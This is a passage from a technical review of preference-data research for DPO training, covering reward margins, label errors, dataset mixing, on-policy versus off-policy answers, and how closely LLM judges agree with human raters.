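
### Reward margins and unwanted differences

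Researchers who select pairs by their gap usually measure it as a reward margin, the difference between a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Pan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that favour large margins and two that favour moderate ones. They attribute the success of large margins to the quality of the chosen answers, which is usually higher in such pairs.

Margins also depend on which reward model scores the answers. *Less is More* (2025) reports that the pair with the largest margin under one reward model can be ambiguous under another that performs about equally well. It also finds only a weak correlation between reward margins and implicit margins, which are the differences between a DPO model's implicit rewards for the two answers.

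In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why selecting large reward margins and selecting small implicit margins can both work. A perfectly trained DPO model would have an implicit margin equal to the reward margin. They therefore estimated how much a model still has to learn from a pair by subtracting the absolute value of its current implicit margin from the absolute value of the reward margin. By this measure, a pair with a large reward margin is of little use if the model already separates the two answers well.

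Using absolute values also guards against some labelling mistakes. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. Plain subtraction would give 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7 and make the mislabelled pair look extremely valuable. Subtracting absolute values gives 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. Huang and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma models on the top 40% of pairs by each measure and got the best results with the combined measure. They did not hold the quality of the chosen answers fixed, so this result concerns how to select pairs and doesn't settle which answer matters more.

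Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, suggest that the useful quantity is how much of the difference between two answers concerns quality. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two pairs have the same reward margin but the other two measures are three times as large for one pair, that pair's DCRM is about a third as high.

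They built five datasets from UltraFeedback's prompts and used them to train two small Llama models. The table shows each dataset's average DCRM, multiplied by 100,000, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after training.

| Answers written by | Chosen by | LLaMA-2-7B: DCRM | LLaMA-2-7B: win rate | LLaMA-3.2-1B: DCRM | LLaMA-3.2-1B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.6 | – | 14.2 |
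| The model itself | Reward model | 4.54 | 22.4 | 7.53 | 22.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 2.87 | 15.9 | 3.15 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward model | 1.59 | 15.5 | 1.68 | 19.4 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one each | Reward model | 1.13 | 14.1 | 1.17 | 20.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral, one each | Always Gemma's answer | 0.43 | 13.3 | 0.44 | 10.3 |

Across a larger set of trained models, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the gain in win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. The quality of the chosen answers doesn't easily explain the LLaMA-2 results. Gemma-2-9B is a much stronger model than LLaMA-2-7B, yet LLaMA-2 gained about three times as much from its own answers as from Gemma's. On-policy data may have other advantages, though, so this comparison doesn't show that the lower density of unwanted differences caused the larger gain.

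Huang and Goyal then chose new pairs from the same sets of five sampled answers, taking the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward margin. For LLaMA-3.2 trained on Mistral's answers, this cut the average number of edits between the paired answers from 526 to 339 and the reward margin by about a sixth, and performance improved. The original method always used the highest-scoring answer as chosen, so the new chosen answers can't have scored higher and were probably a little worse on average. Neither simple theory predicts that a model would improve with a smaller gap and no better chosen answers.

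### Gains from pairs of weak answers

The most direct challenge to Pan and colleagues is the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write a better answer than either. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* tested this on the same Tülu 3 SFT model. Qwen-2.5-3B wrote every chosen answer and the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B wrote every rejected one, with no judge comparing them. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The Tülu 3 mixture, which relies on much stronger models, gave 63.0.

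Qwen-2.5-3B was about as good as the Tülu model on average, so its answers were not all weak. The other pairings are stronger evidence that a model can improve by training on answers from a model no better than itself. Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.7% on GSM8K and the Tülu model 76.0%, but training the Tülu model to prefer Llama-3.2-3B's answers to those of the 1B version raised its score to 81.5%. Qwen-2.5-1.5B averaged only 45.8 across the benchmarks, and pairing it with the 0.5B version still raised the Tülu model's average to 59.3. The paper gives a short theoretical argument for how this can happen. In a simple classifier, moving towards a weak teacher and away from a weaker one can cancel some of their shared errors, so that the net update is in the right direction.

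Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found similar results for reasoning. SFT on solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model made Nemotron-8B worse at mathematics. DPO with the same solutions as chosen and a 3-billion-parameter model's solutions as rejected improved it about as much as DPO on checked solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Using stronger models for the chosen solutions barely changed the mathematics scores but steadily improved results in science and programming, which were absent from the training data. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for this transfer, but they kept the rejected model fixed, so the chosen solutions improved as the gap widened, as in the "worst as rejected" experiments by Pan and colleagues. The transfer could therefore be due to either the better chosen solutions or the wider gap.

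Lee and colleagues' test of correct and incorrect solutions is also hard to interpret. All four combinations raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. The model may have learned from the quality of the reasoning steps, as Lee and colleagues suggest. But DPO on any solutions of this type might help a little, which a run with random labels could test.

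Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) had much less success with single pairs of models in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Training OLMo-2-1B on its original preference data, which came from many models and an LLM judge, raised its average score across four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it instead on answers to the same prompts from one larger and one smaller model lowered that score by 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs.

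They blame differences in style between the models. If the larger model uses bold text in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing from bold text alone identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time, however large the dataset. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier using only such formatting features told one pair of models apart almost perfectly. This matters because the DPO formula raises the probability of whatever is more common among the chosen answers, whether or not it makes them better. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average gain for three of four trained models. For Gemma-2-2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points.

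### What could reconcile the findings

The size of the gap may matter only up to a point. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pan and colleagues may have tested only gaps larger than that, where any further improvement would depend mostly on the quality of the chosen answer. Their reward model uses a different scale, so the two sets of gaps can't be compared directly.

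Improving the chosen answer seems to help only up to a similar limit. In the Qwen comparison, stronger chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, after which further improvement made little difference. Pan and colleagues' low-scoring chosen answers may have been well below that level, which would explain why improving them helped so much. Scoring the SFT model's own answers to the same prompts with their reward model would test this and take little compute.

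Good chosen answers don't guarantee that training improves a model. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the best answers in the comparison, but pairing them with rejected answers from the 32B or 14B version left the Tülu model worse than before training. During these runs, Tülu's probabilities for both the chosen and rejected answers fell. The researchers suspect that DPO was teaching Tülu to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

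The success of the Qwen-2.5 pairs is harder to reconcile with the failure of the pairs in Curci and colleagues. In the earlier work, training OLMo-2-7B on the Qwen-2.5 pairs also raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than OLMo's original preference data did. Curci and colleagues used a smaller OLMo model, other pairs of models and different benchmarks. Perhaps the Qwen-2.5 models differ less from each other in style, or a larger model is less easily misled by such differences. Training OLMo-2-1B on the Qwen-2.5 pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

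Beta could also explain some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used the same beta for every DPO run, but under their formula a dataset with a weak contrast can have the same optimum as one with a stronger contrast and a higher beta.

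## How much do label errors, task mix and the source of the answers matter?

A good answer can improve a model only if the label marks it as the better one. Preference datasets also differ in their tasks and in who or what wrote the answers. Researchers have varied label errors, task mix and answer source, though often more than one at a time. Much of the work on label errors concerns reward models.

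### Scale, label noise and information content

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) proposed three measures for comparing preference datasets. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained separate reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained no DPO models, so their results show how well a model ranks answers and are only indirect evidence of how well it would write them.

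Each time the training set doubled, accuracy on held-out pairs rose most for PKU-SafeRLHF, by 2.4% to 4.7%. Reaching 95% of the final accuracy took at least half of that dataset, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. On RewardBench, more data from the same dataset often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The subject of the data mattered more than the amount. UltraFeedback gave the best chat scores and PKU-SafeRLHF the best safety scores at every size, and 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF, presumably on safety.

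To measure robustness to label noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. With 30% of pairs swapped, models trained on UltraFeedback or Arena votes kept 92% to 95% of their peak accuracy, compared with 85% to 94% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 79% to 93% for HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues describe all four datasets as extremely tolerant of noise.

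These percentages understate the damage because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would score 71% of the peak. The worst HH-RLHF result, 79% of the peak, would then be 55% accuracy, and the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. UltraFeedback does look robust, because with a peak of 75%, its worst result would still be 70% accuracy.

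A short calculation shows why random errors do so little harm to rankings. Suppose that labellers prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is then swapped at random. The probability in the data becomes

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as fewer than half of the labels are swapped, $p'$ stays on the same side of 50% as $p$, so the better answer still wins more often. But the preference looks weaker, so with 30% of labels swapped, a preference of 90% becomes 66%. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased.

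This weakening could matter more for DPO. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 90% corresponds to a reward difference of 2.20, and one of 66% to 0.66. With a beta of 0.1, a perfectly trained DPO model would shift the log-odds between the two answers by 22 with clean labels, but by only 6.6 with noisy ones. It would still rank the pair correctly, but training would do much less to make it write the better answer. A lower beta might partly make up for this, but it would not help with errors that follow a pattern, such as labellers favouring confident but wrong answers, because the model would learn the pattern.

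The third measure, information content, is based on how similar the two answers in a pair are. Shen and colleagues called a pair "high information" if the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings was below 0.8. HH-RLHF has far more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback. Training on high-information pairs often helped the smallest reward model, but for models with a billion or more parameters it was little better than training on a random sample of the same size. This is unsurprising, since two answers can be very different without one being better.

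### How many labels are wrong?

*When Data is the Algorithm* compared five datasets and used the reward model FsfairX to score both answers in every pair. In the Tülu 3 mixture, the ORPO mix, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The share was higher for the code pairs, whose rejected programs contain deliberate bugs.

Some or all of the disputed pairs may be labelled correctly. If every label were right and the reward model were 78% accurate, the two would agree on 78% of pairs. They would agree equally often if the reward model were 90% accurate, 85% of the labels were right and the model's errors were independent of the label errors, but then about three fifths of the disputed pairs would have wrong labels. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and 78% would be a normal accuracy for a reward model. The separate reward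 models that Lin and colleagues trained ranked 77% of held-out pairs correctly, even when those pairs came from the same dataset as the training data.

FsfairX is also not fully independent of the labels, because its training data included UltraFeedback. It still ranks so many UltraFeedback pairs in the opposite order to the labels that many of these pairs probably contain answers of similar quality. GPT-4 sometimes gave both answers the same score, and such a pair has no correct order. The researchers tried a second reward model on two of the datasets and found a similar spread of score differences, but this doesn't show that the two models disagree with the labels on the same pairs.

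Some labels are plainly wrong. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the prompt asks who sings a particular song in the film *Overboard* and demands a short answer. GPT-4 gave 2.75 to one model's correct answer, "LaVern Baker", and 3.25 to another model's response, which named Cher and then went on to an unrelated question about a poem.

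They also tested whether new labels would work better. They scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, then took the 1% of UltraFeedback where these scores agreed least with GPT-4's labels. When they trained LLaMA-3-8B on this data with DPO, replacing GPT-4's labels with ones based on the similarity scores raised its win rate on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, from 25.6% to 28.8%. With SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model, the win rate fell from 30.9% to 28.1%. On a second benchmark, the new labels helped by about a point or less with each method.

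These mixed results may reflect how the pairs were selected more than the quality of the labels. The researchers measured the match with cosine similarity, which order barely affects when all the labels are similar positive numbers. In the *Overboard* example, the match is 0.67, and putting GPT-4's four scores in the correct order would raise it only to 0.74. The worst 1% could therefore contain many correctly ordered pairs.

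Dropping the disputed pairs gave more consistent results. *When Data is the Algorithm* removed every pair that FsfairX ranked opposite to the dataset's label, then retrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the rest. The table shows the change in average score across the 14 benchmarks.

| Dataset without disputed pairs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | +0.98 | +0.92 |
| ORPO mix | +0.87 | +0.57 |
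| UltraFeedback | +1.46 | +0.65 |
| HelpSteer2 | +0.92 | +1.54 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.46 | +0.71 |

All ten scores rose, although the models were trained on less data. None of the benchmarks uses an LLM judge, so the gains can't come from a judge that favours the same answers as the reward model. The study has no runs with the same number of pairs dropped at random, but random removal would more likely have lowered the scores than raised them. The gains were uneven, though, and more than half of Llama's gain from the filtered Tülu 3 mixture came from two benchmarks, one of which was TruthfulQA, where higher scores are hard to interpret.

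The filter also helped on HelpSteer3, where dropping disputed pairs raised the average over the two leaderboards by 0.5 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered the average by 0.9 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen, though this also removed more data.

Disputed pairs therefore seem to be worse training data than the rest, either because their labels are wrong or because the answers are too similar in quality to rank. Reversing the labels instead of dropping the pairs would help distinguish these explanations. It should improve the model further if most of the labels are wrong, but make little difference if most of the pairs are near-ties.

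### How the researchers built UltraMix

The same researchers used these scores to build UltraMix from all five datasets. They also had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct sort the prompts into twelve task types and rate each prompt's difficulty and quality (how clear and specific it was).

1. They kept a pair only if its prompt was rated "good" or "excellent" and was harder than "very easy", and if the reward model agreed with the label.
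2. In each general dataset, they dropped the quarter of pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest reward scores. From the code pairs, they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
3. Where a prompt appeared more than once, they kept the pair with the highest-scoring chosen answer. This left 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs to improve mathematics and programming.
5. They added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with high-scoring chosen answers, accepting prompts of only "average" quality. The final version has 190,000 pairs.

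The next table compares the three versions with the Tülu 3 mixture, with Llama's score first and Qwen's second.

| Dataset | Average | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | 53.96 / 59.56 | 80.4 / 78.0 | 79.5 / 76.8 | 22.7 / 43.1 | 67.2 / 80.5 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.16 / 60.48 | 79.4 / 77.3 | 80.0 / 79.2 | 21.2 / 47.6 | 65.6 / 78.1 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.36 / 61.62 | 80.2 / 78.7 | 80.9 / 81.3 | 22.0 / 48.8 | 68.1 / 81.1 |
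| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.04 / 62.05 | 81.1 / 79.9 | 82.5 / 82.7 | 23.6 / 49.6 | 69.1 / 82.3 |

The first UltraMix, with 170,000 pairs, was barely better than the Tülu 3 mixture on Llama, and slightly worse if TruthfulQA is left out. Both models also did worse on instruction following (IFEval) and programming. The researchers suspect that filtering on quality and reward had removed useful instruction-following examples. Their breakdown by task supports this. UltraMix had about 53,000 information-seeking pairs, compared with about 105,000 in the Tülu 3 mixture, and fewer than 10,000 reasoning pairs, compared with 25,000. It had slightly more coding pairs.

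The cut-off in step 2 may partly explain the IFEval losses. A reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so its scores are unreliable for comparing answers to different prompts. FsfairX gave higher scores to answers to harder and more detailed prompts, so a short, correct reply to a plain question could fall below the cut-off because of the type of question. However, the evidence that filtering harmed instruction following is weak, because the losses were only 1.0 and 0.8 points in single runs.

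The last 3,000 pairs seem to have had a surprisingly large effect. They make up 1.6% of the final dataset, or about 23 training steps, yet scores rose on 13 of the 14 benchmarks for both Llama and Qwen. The average score also rose for all six other models, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. The researchers take this as support for earlier findings that instruction-following examples improve performance on other tasks.

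However, the last step must have changed more than 3,000 pairs. The breakdown by source implies that it removed almost 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs and added almost 12,000 from the Tülu 3 mixture, perhaps because the researchers removed duplicates again. According to the task breakdown, the previous step added about 7,000 pairs in mathematics and coding, but also about 10,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs. The improvements are consistent enough to be real, but they can't be credited to 3,000 instruction-following examples.

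The researchers also trained models with parts of the recipe left out.

| Training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Tülu 3 mixture without disputed pairs | 54.94 | 60.48 |
| All five datasets, dropping only disputed pairs | 51.74 | 57.77 |
| All five datasets, filtering only on prompt quality | 53.29 | 58.18 |
| UltraMix recipe, but keeping disputed pairs | 52.86 | 58.79 |
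| Full UltraMix recipe | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The UltraMix paper concludes that the filters work only in combination, since no single filter applied to the pooled datasets beat the Tülu 3 mixture. But dropping disputed pairs from the Tülu 3 mixture alone did as well as the 170,000-pair UltraMix on Qwen and better on Llama. That one filter gave 47% of the final UltraMix's lead over the Tülu 3 mixture on Llama and 37% on Qwen, and it is a much simpler first step for a developer who already has a reward model.

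The same filter did worse on the pooled data, so something in the other four datasets probably lowered the scores. The code pairs are an obvious candidate, because most of them would pass this filter and training on them alone harmed Llama's general abilities. The full recipe kept only about a quarter of them. If they are the cause, part of UltraMix's advantage comes from limiting the amount of code. Removing the code pairs from the pooled data and training again would test this.

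### Answers from the model itself or from others

On-policy pairs consist of the trained model's own answers, so the rejected answers are ones the model writes. This is an advantage because making an answer less likely has little direct effect if the model would almost never have produced it. But the chosen answer can only be as good as the best one sampled, which is a problem for a weak model.

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared off-policy pairs, made from UltraFeedback's answers, with on-policy pairs, made from the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts. PairRM, a model that compares two answers, labelled both sets, so neither the prompts nor the labeller's preferences explain the difference in results. Each model had two rounds of DPO, and the study tested every combination of the two kinds of data across the rounds. The table gives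 length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model) and the SFT version of Zephyr.

| First round | Second round | Llama | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
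| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

On-policy data was better for Llama in every round. Phi-2 hardly improved with either kind, though off-policy data was better. The order mattered most for Zephyr, which scored 33.3% with off-policy data followed by on-policy data, compared with 19.2% with two on-policy rounds.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages of training. At first, when a model has learned little about preferences, it needs varied answers. Later, it benefits more from high-quality ones. They tested this by training Zephyr on answers from Llama, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, training on Llama's answers gave a win rate of 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for UltraFeedback's. After a round on UltraFeedback, training on Llama's answers gave 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for more UltraFeedback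 data. Both sets were off-policy for Zephyr, so a difference between on-policy and off-policy data can't explain the reversal.

Zephyr's own answers still gave the best result in the second round, a length-corrected win rate of 33.3%. But their lead over Llama's answers depends on the length correction, since the uncorrected win rates were nearly equal (36.9% and 37.0%).

The study also gives a rule for choosing the data before training. PairRM compares the model's own answers with the dataset's answers to the same prompts. If the model's answers win more than half of the comparisons, the developer uses them (on-policy data), and otherwise uses the dataset's answers (off-policy data). At the start, Llama won 62%, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. After a round of off-policy training, Zephyr won 66%, and the rule correctly predicted that Zephyr would now gain more from its own answers. Across these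 three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases. Many of these cases were easy to predict, because three of the five models were weak and always did better with off-policy data.

The rule's success suggests that much of the on-policy advantage comes from answer quality. A strong model writes better answers than those in UltraFeedback, which came from models available in 2023, and higher-quality chosen answers also helped in Pan and colleagues' experiments. But quality can't be the whole explanation, because in Huang and Goyal's experiments LLaMA-2-7B gained more from its own answers than from those of the much stronger Gemma-2-9B.

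Learning from a model's own answers did not reliably improve transfer either in the study by Karouzos and colleagues, where GRPO beat DPO on news summaries in only three of six cases. GRPO and DPO also differ in their training method, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a test that uses DPO throughout.

### Which explanation has the strongest evidence?

The experimental evidence is strongest for the source of the answers, because Sun and colleagues varied it while keeping the prompts, labeller and training method the same. The effects were large. After a first round of off-policy training, Llama's second-round scores differed by more than 12 points between the two kinds of data. But the better source depended on the model, and all the results come from one benchmark with an LLM judge.

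Removing disputed labels helped in all ten runs and on tests that need no judge, but usually by a point or less, and there was no random control. Shen and colleagues tested label errors more cleanly by swapping labels at random, but they showed the effect only on reward models.

The evidence on task mix is less direct. Training only on code clearly changes which skills improve, but UltraMix changed the tasks, labels and sources together, so its results don't isolate the effect of task mix. The number of pairs for a task also doesn't predict the results well. The ORPO mix has about 13,000 mathematics pairs and the Tülu 3 mixture about 46,000, yet the ORPO mix gave higher scores on GSM8K and the Tülu 3 mixture on MATH.

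The evidence that prompt quality matters is weaker than the evidence for the other factors. About 35% of HelpSteer2's prompts were rated "average" or worse, compared with less than 25% in the other datasets, and HelpSteer2 produced small gains. But it is also by far the smallest of the five datasets, which could explain the small gains. Better prompts tended to have chosen answers with higher reward scores, but this is only a correlation, and the reward model may give higher scores to longer or more detailed answers, which such prompts tend to produce. When the researchers filtered the pooled data on prompt quality alone, both models trained on it scored lower than when trained on the unfiltered Tülu 3 mixture.

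## How closely do LLM judges agree with people, and how do answer order and formatting sway them?

Developers use win rates from LLM judges to estimate how often people would prefer a model's answers. The judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other, both in the paper that introduced DPO and in a recent check of GPT-5-nano. But a judge can agree that often and still get the win rate wrong by more than ten percentage points if its errors mostly favour one side.

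### The human study in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of Reddit summaries with those of about 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a computer science background, who judged 25 pairs each. They compared the DPO model, the SFT model, and a PPO model with highly random sampling against the same PPO model when it always chose its most probable next token. The PPO model with highly random sampling wrote the worst summaries of the three. GPT-4 judged with both of its summary prompts, the simple one and the one that also asked for concision.

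| | DPO | SFT | PPO, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate according to people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concision prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Agreement with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| Agreement with people, concision prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Agreement between two people | 65% | – | 87% |

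On the DPO summaries, GPT-4 with the simple prompt agreed with people in 70% of judgements, more often than people agreed with each other (65%). Yet DPO beat its opponent in 58% of comparisons when people judged and only 47% when GPT-4 did, so they disagreed about which was better overall. The concision prompt raised GPT-4's figure to 54%, much closer to the human one, but lowered agreement to 67%. Rafailov and colleagues used that prompt for their main results and concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for human judges.

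Agreement and win rate can diverge because a judge can make two opposite errors. Let $a$ be the share of judgements in which the person preferred DPO and GPT-4 did not, and $b$ the share in which GPT-4 preferred DPO and the person did not. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - (a + b), \qquad \text{judge's win rate} - \text{people's win rate} = b - a$$

Agreement depends on the total number of errors, $a + b$, while the error in the win rate depends only on the difference, $b - a$. With the simple prompt, the total is 30% and the difference is −11%, so GPT-4 turned DPO wins into losses in about 20.5% of comparisons ($a$) and losses into wins in about 9.5% ($b$). With the concision prompt, the figures are 18.5% and 14.5%, so GPT-4 made slightly more errors but they nearly cancelled out. Disagreements between two people from the same group also cancel out over many comparisons, because neither person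 favours either side more than the group does.

The SFT results are more worrying because GPT-4 gave the SFT model win rates that were 16 and 11 points too low, even though it agreed with people more often than it did on DPO. By the same calculation, about four in five of its errors went against the SFT model. People put DPO 15 points ahead of SFT, while GPT-4 put it 20 or 22 points ahead, depending on the prompt. So subtracting one model's win rate from another's may not remove a judge's bias, although chance could explain the extra 5 to 7 points in a study this small.

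High agreement may also just mean that the comparison was easy. People preferred the opponent to the randomly sampled PPO summaries 83% of the time, so a judge that always picked the opponent would have agreed with them that often, compared with 85% to 86% for GPT-4.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose 77% of people prefer the same summary in each pair. Two people then agree in $0.77^2 + 0.23^2$, or about 65%, of cases, but a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a person in 77%. GPT-4's agreement rates of 70% and 67% on DPO may therefore leave more room for improvement than the comparison with human agreement suggests.

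### Newer judges

Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's judgments with those of volunteers on their two forums, engineering and cooking. Three volunteers per forum judged 60 pairs, each containing a model's answer and the forum's chosen answer. Leaving out ties, GPT-5-nano agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 78% of engineering pairs and 62% to 80% of cooking pairs. The volunteers agreed with one another on 69% of engineering pairs and 77% of cooking pairs.

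With so few pairs, each of the judge's agreement rates is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction. Some of the agreement also comes from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The volunteer who agreed with GPT-5-nano 80% of the time had a kappa of 0.30, which implies that chance would have produced about 71% agreement. Kappa between the judge and each volunteer ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, no worse than between the volunteers themselves, where it averaged 0.25 and 0.30.

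The check has two larger gaps. Karouzos and colleagues don't report win rates from the volunteers' judgements, so a bias like GPT-4's could have gone unnoticed. They also didn't check GPT-5-nano on summaries, where the win rates it gave differed much more between training methods than they did on forum answers.

More capable judges may not agree with people much better. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, code-change descriptions and code readability. On all three, the best judge from the original study agreed with people less well than a human rater did. Three much newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. However, these judges rated one text at a time, and might do better at choosing between two answers.

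He and colleagues also show that a common comparison unfairly favours LLM judges over human raters. Researchers often measure a judge against the median of several people's ratings, but measure people against each other individually. The median is easier to agree with because it smooths out personal quirks. He and colleagues therefore compared each person with the median of the other raters, which reduced an apparent advantage for GPT-4 on the descriptions that people disagreed about most. The checks of GPT-4 on Reddit summaries and GPT-5-nano on forum answers avoid this problem because they compared the judge with individuals.

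*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of LLM judges on pairs of answers. Its English prompts are 100 questions from AlpacaEval and 25 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, both of which researchers have used to test DPO models. It also includes translations of 20 of the AlpacaEval questions into six other languages. Five models answered each prompt, and annotators compared the answers in pairs for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They could choose either answer or a tie. The final benchmark has 2,205 pairs.

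Of twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators most often, in 68.8% of verdicts averaged over languages and criteria. GPT-5 matched them in 65.6% and GPT-4o-mini in 46.6%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because there are three possible verdicts, and annotators called a tie in 95% of safety judgements and 72% of truthfulness judgements. Always giving the most common label would have matched them in 66.0%, and only Gemini did better. The other judges lost much of their agreement by naming a winner where the annotators called a tie.

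The majority vote of the five best judges was slightly less accurate than Gemini alone. The five agreed with one another more than with the annotators, and for overall quality they all gave the same verdict, different from the annotator's, on 12.8% of pairs. Some of these differences may be the annotators' errors, because only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked the work. For the same reason, there is no figure for agreement between people.

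### Answer order

When an LLM judge compares the same two answers in both orders, order bias may lead it to choose the same position both times, and therefore a different answer each time. The table shows how often this happened for seven of the judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' experiments.

| Judge | First position both times | Second position both times | Same verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
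| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5% | 1.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |
| Average of all twelve judges | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

The weaker judges mostly favoured the first answer, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. Qwen3-32B barely favoured either position but still changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, usually from a winner to a tie or the reverse.

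Many researchers, including Rafailov and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues, judge each pair once in a random order. This stops order bias from favouring one model, but it also pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose that position decides a share $\lambda$ of verdicts and that the tested model wins a share $w$ of the rest. Position-based verdicts split evenly under random order, so

$$\text{measured win rate} = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1 - \lambda)\,w$$

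For GPT-4o-mini, $\lambda$ is about 0.29, so a true win rate of 70% would come out as 64%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would come out as 69%. Differences between models shrink in the same proportion, so a weak judge could hide a small improvement. The real effect is probably smaller, because position should matter most when the answers are nearly equal. Mikhailov and colleagues did not test GPT-5-nano, so it's unclear how much position bias affected the win rates in Karouzos and colleagues' study.

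Judging every pair in both orders shows how much answer order affects the verdicts. But if researchers count each pair whose verdict flips as half a win, they get the same expected win rate as with random order, just with less noise. In this simple model, they would have to leave out the flipped pairs to undo the shrinkage towards 50%.

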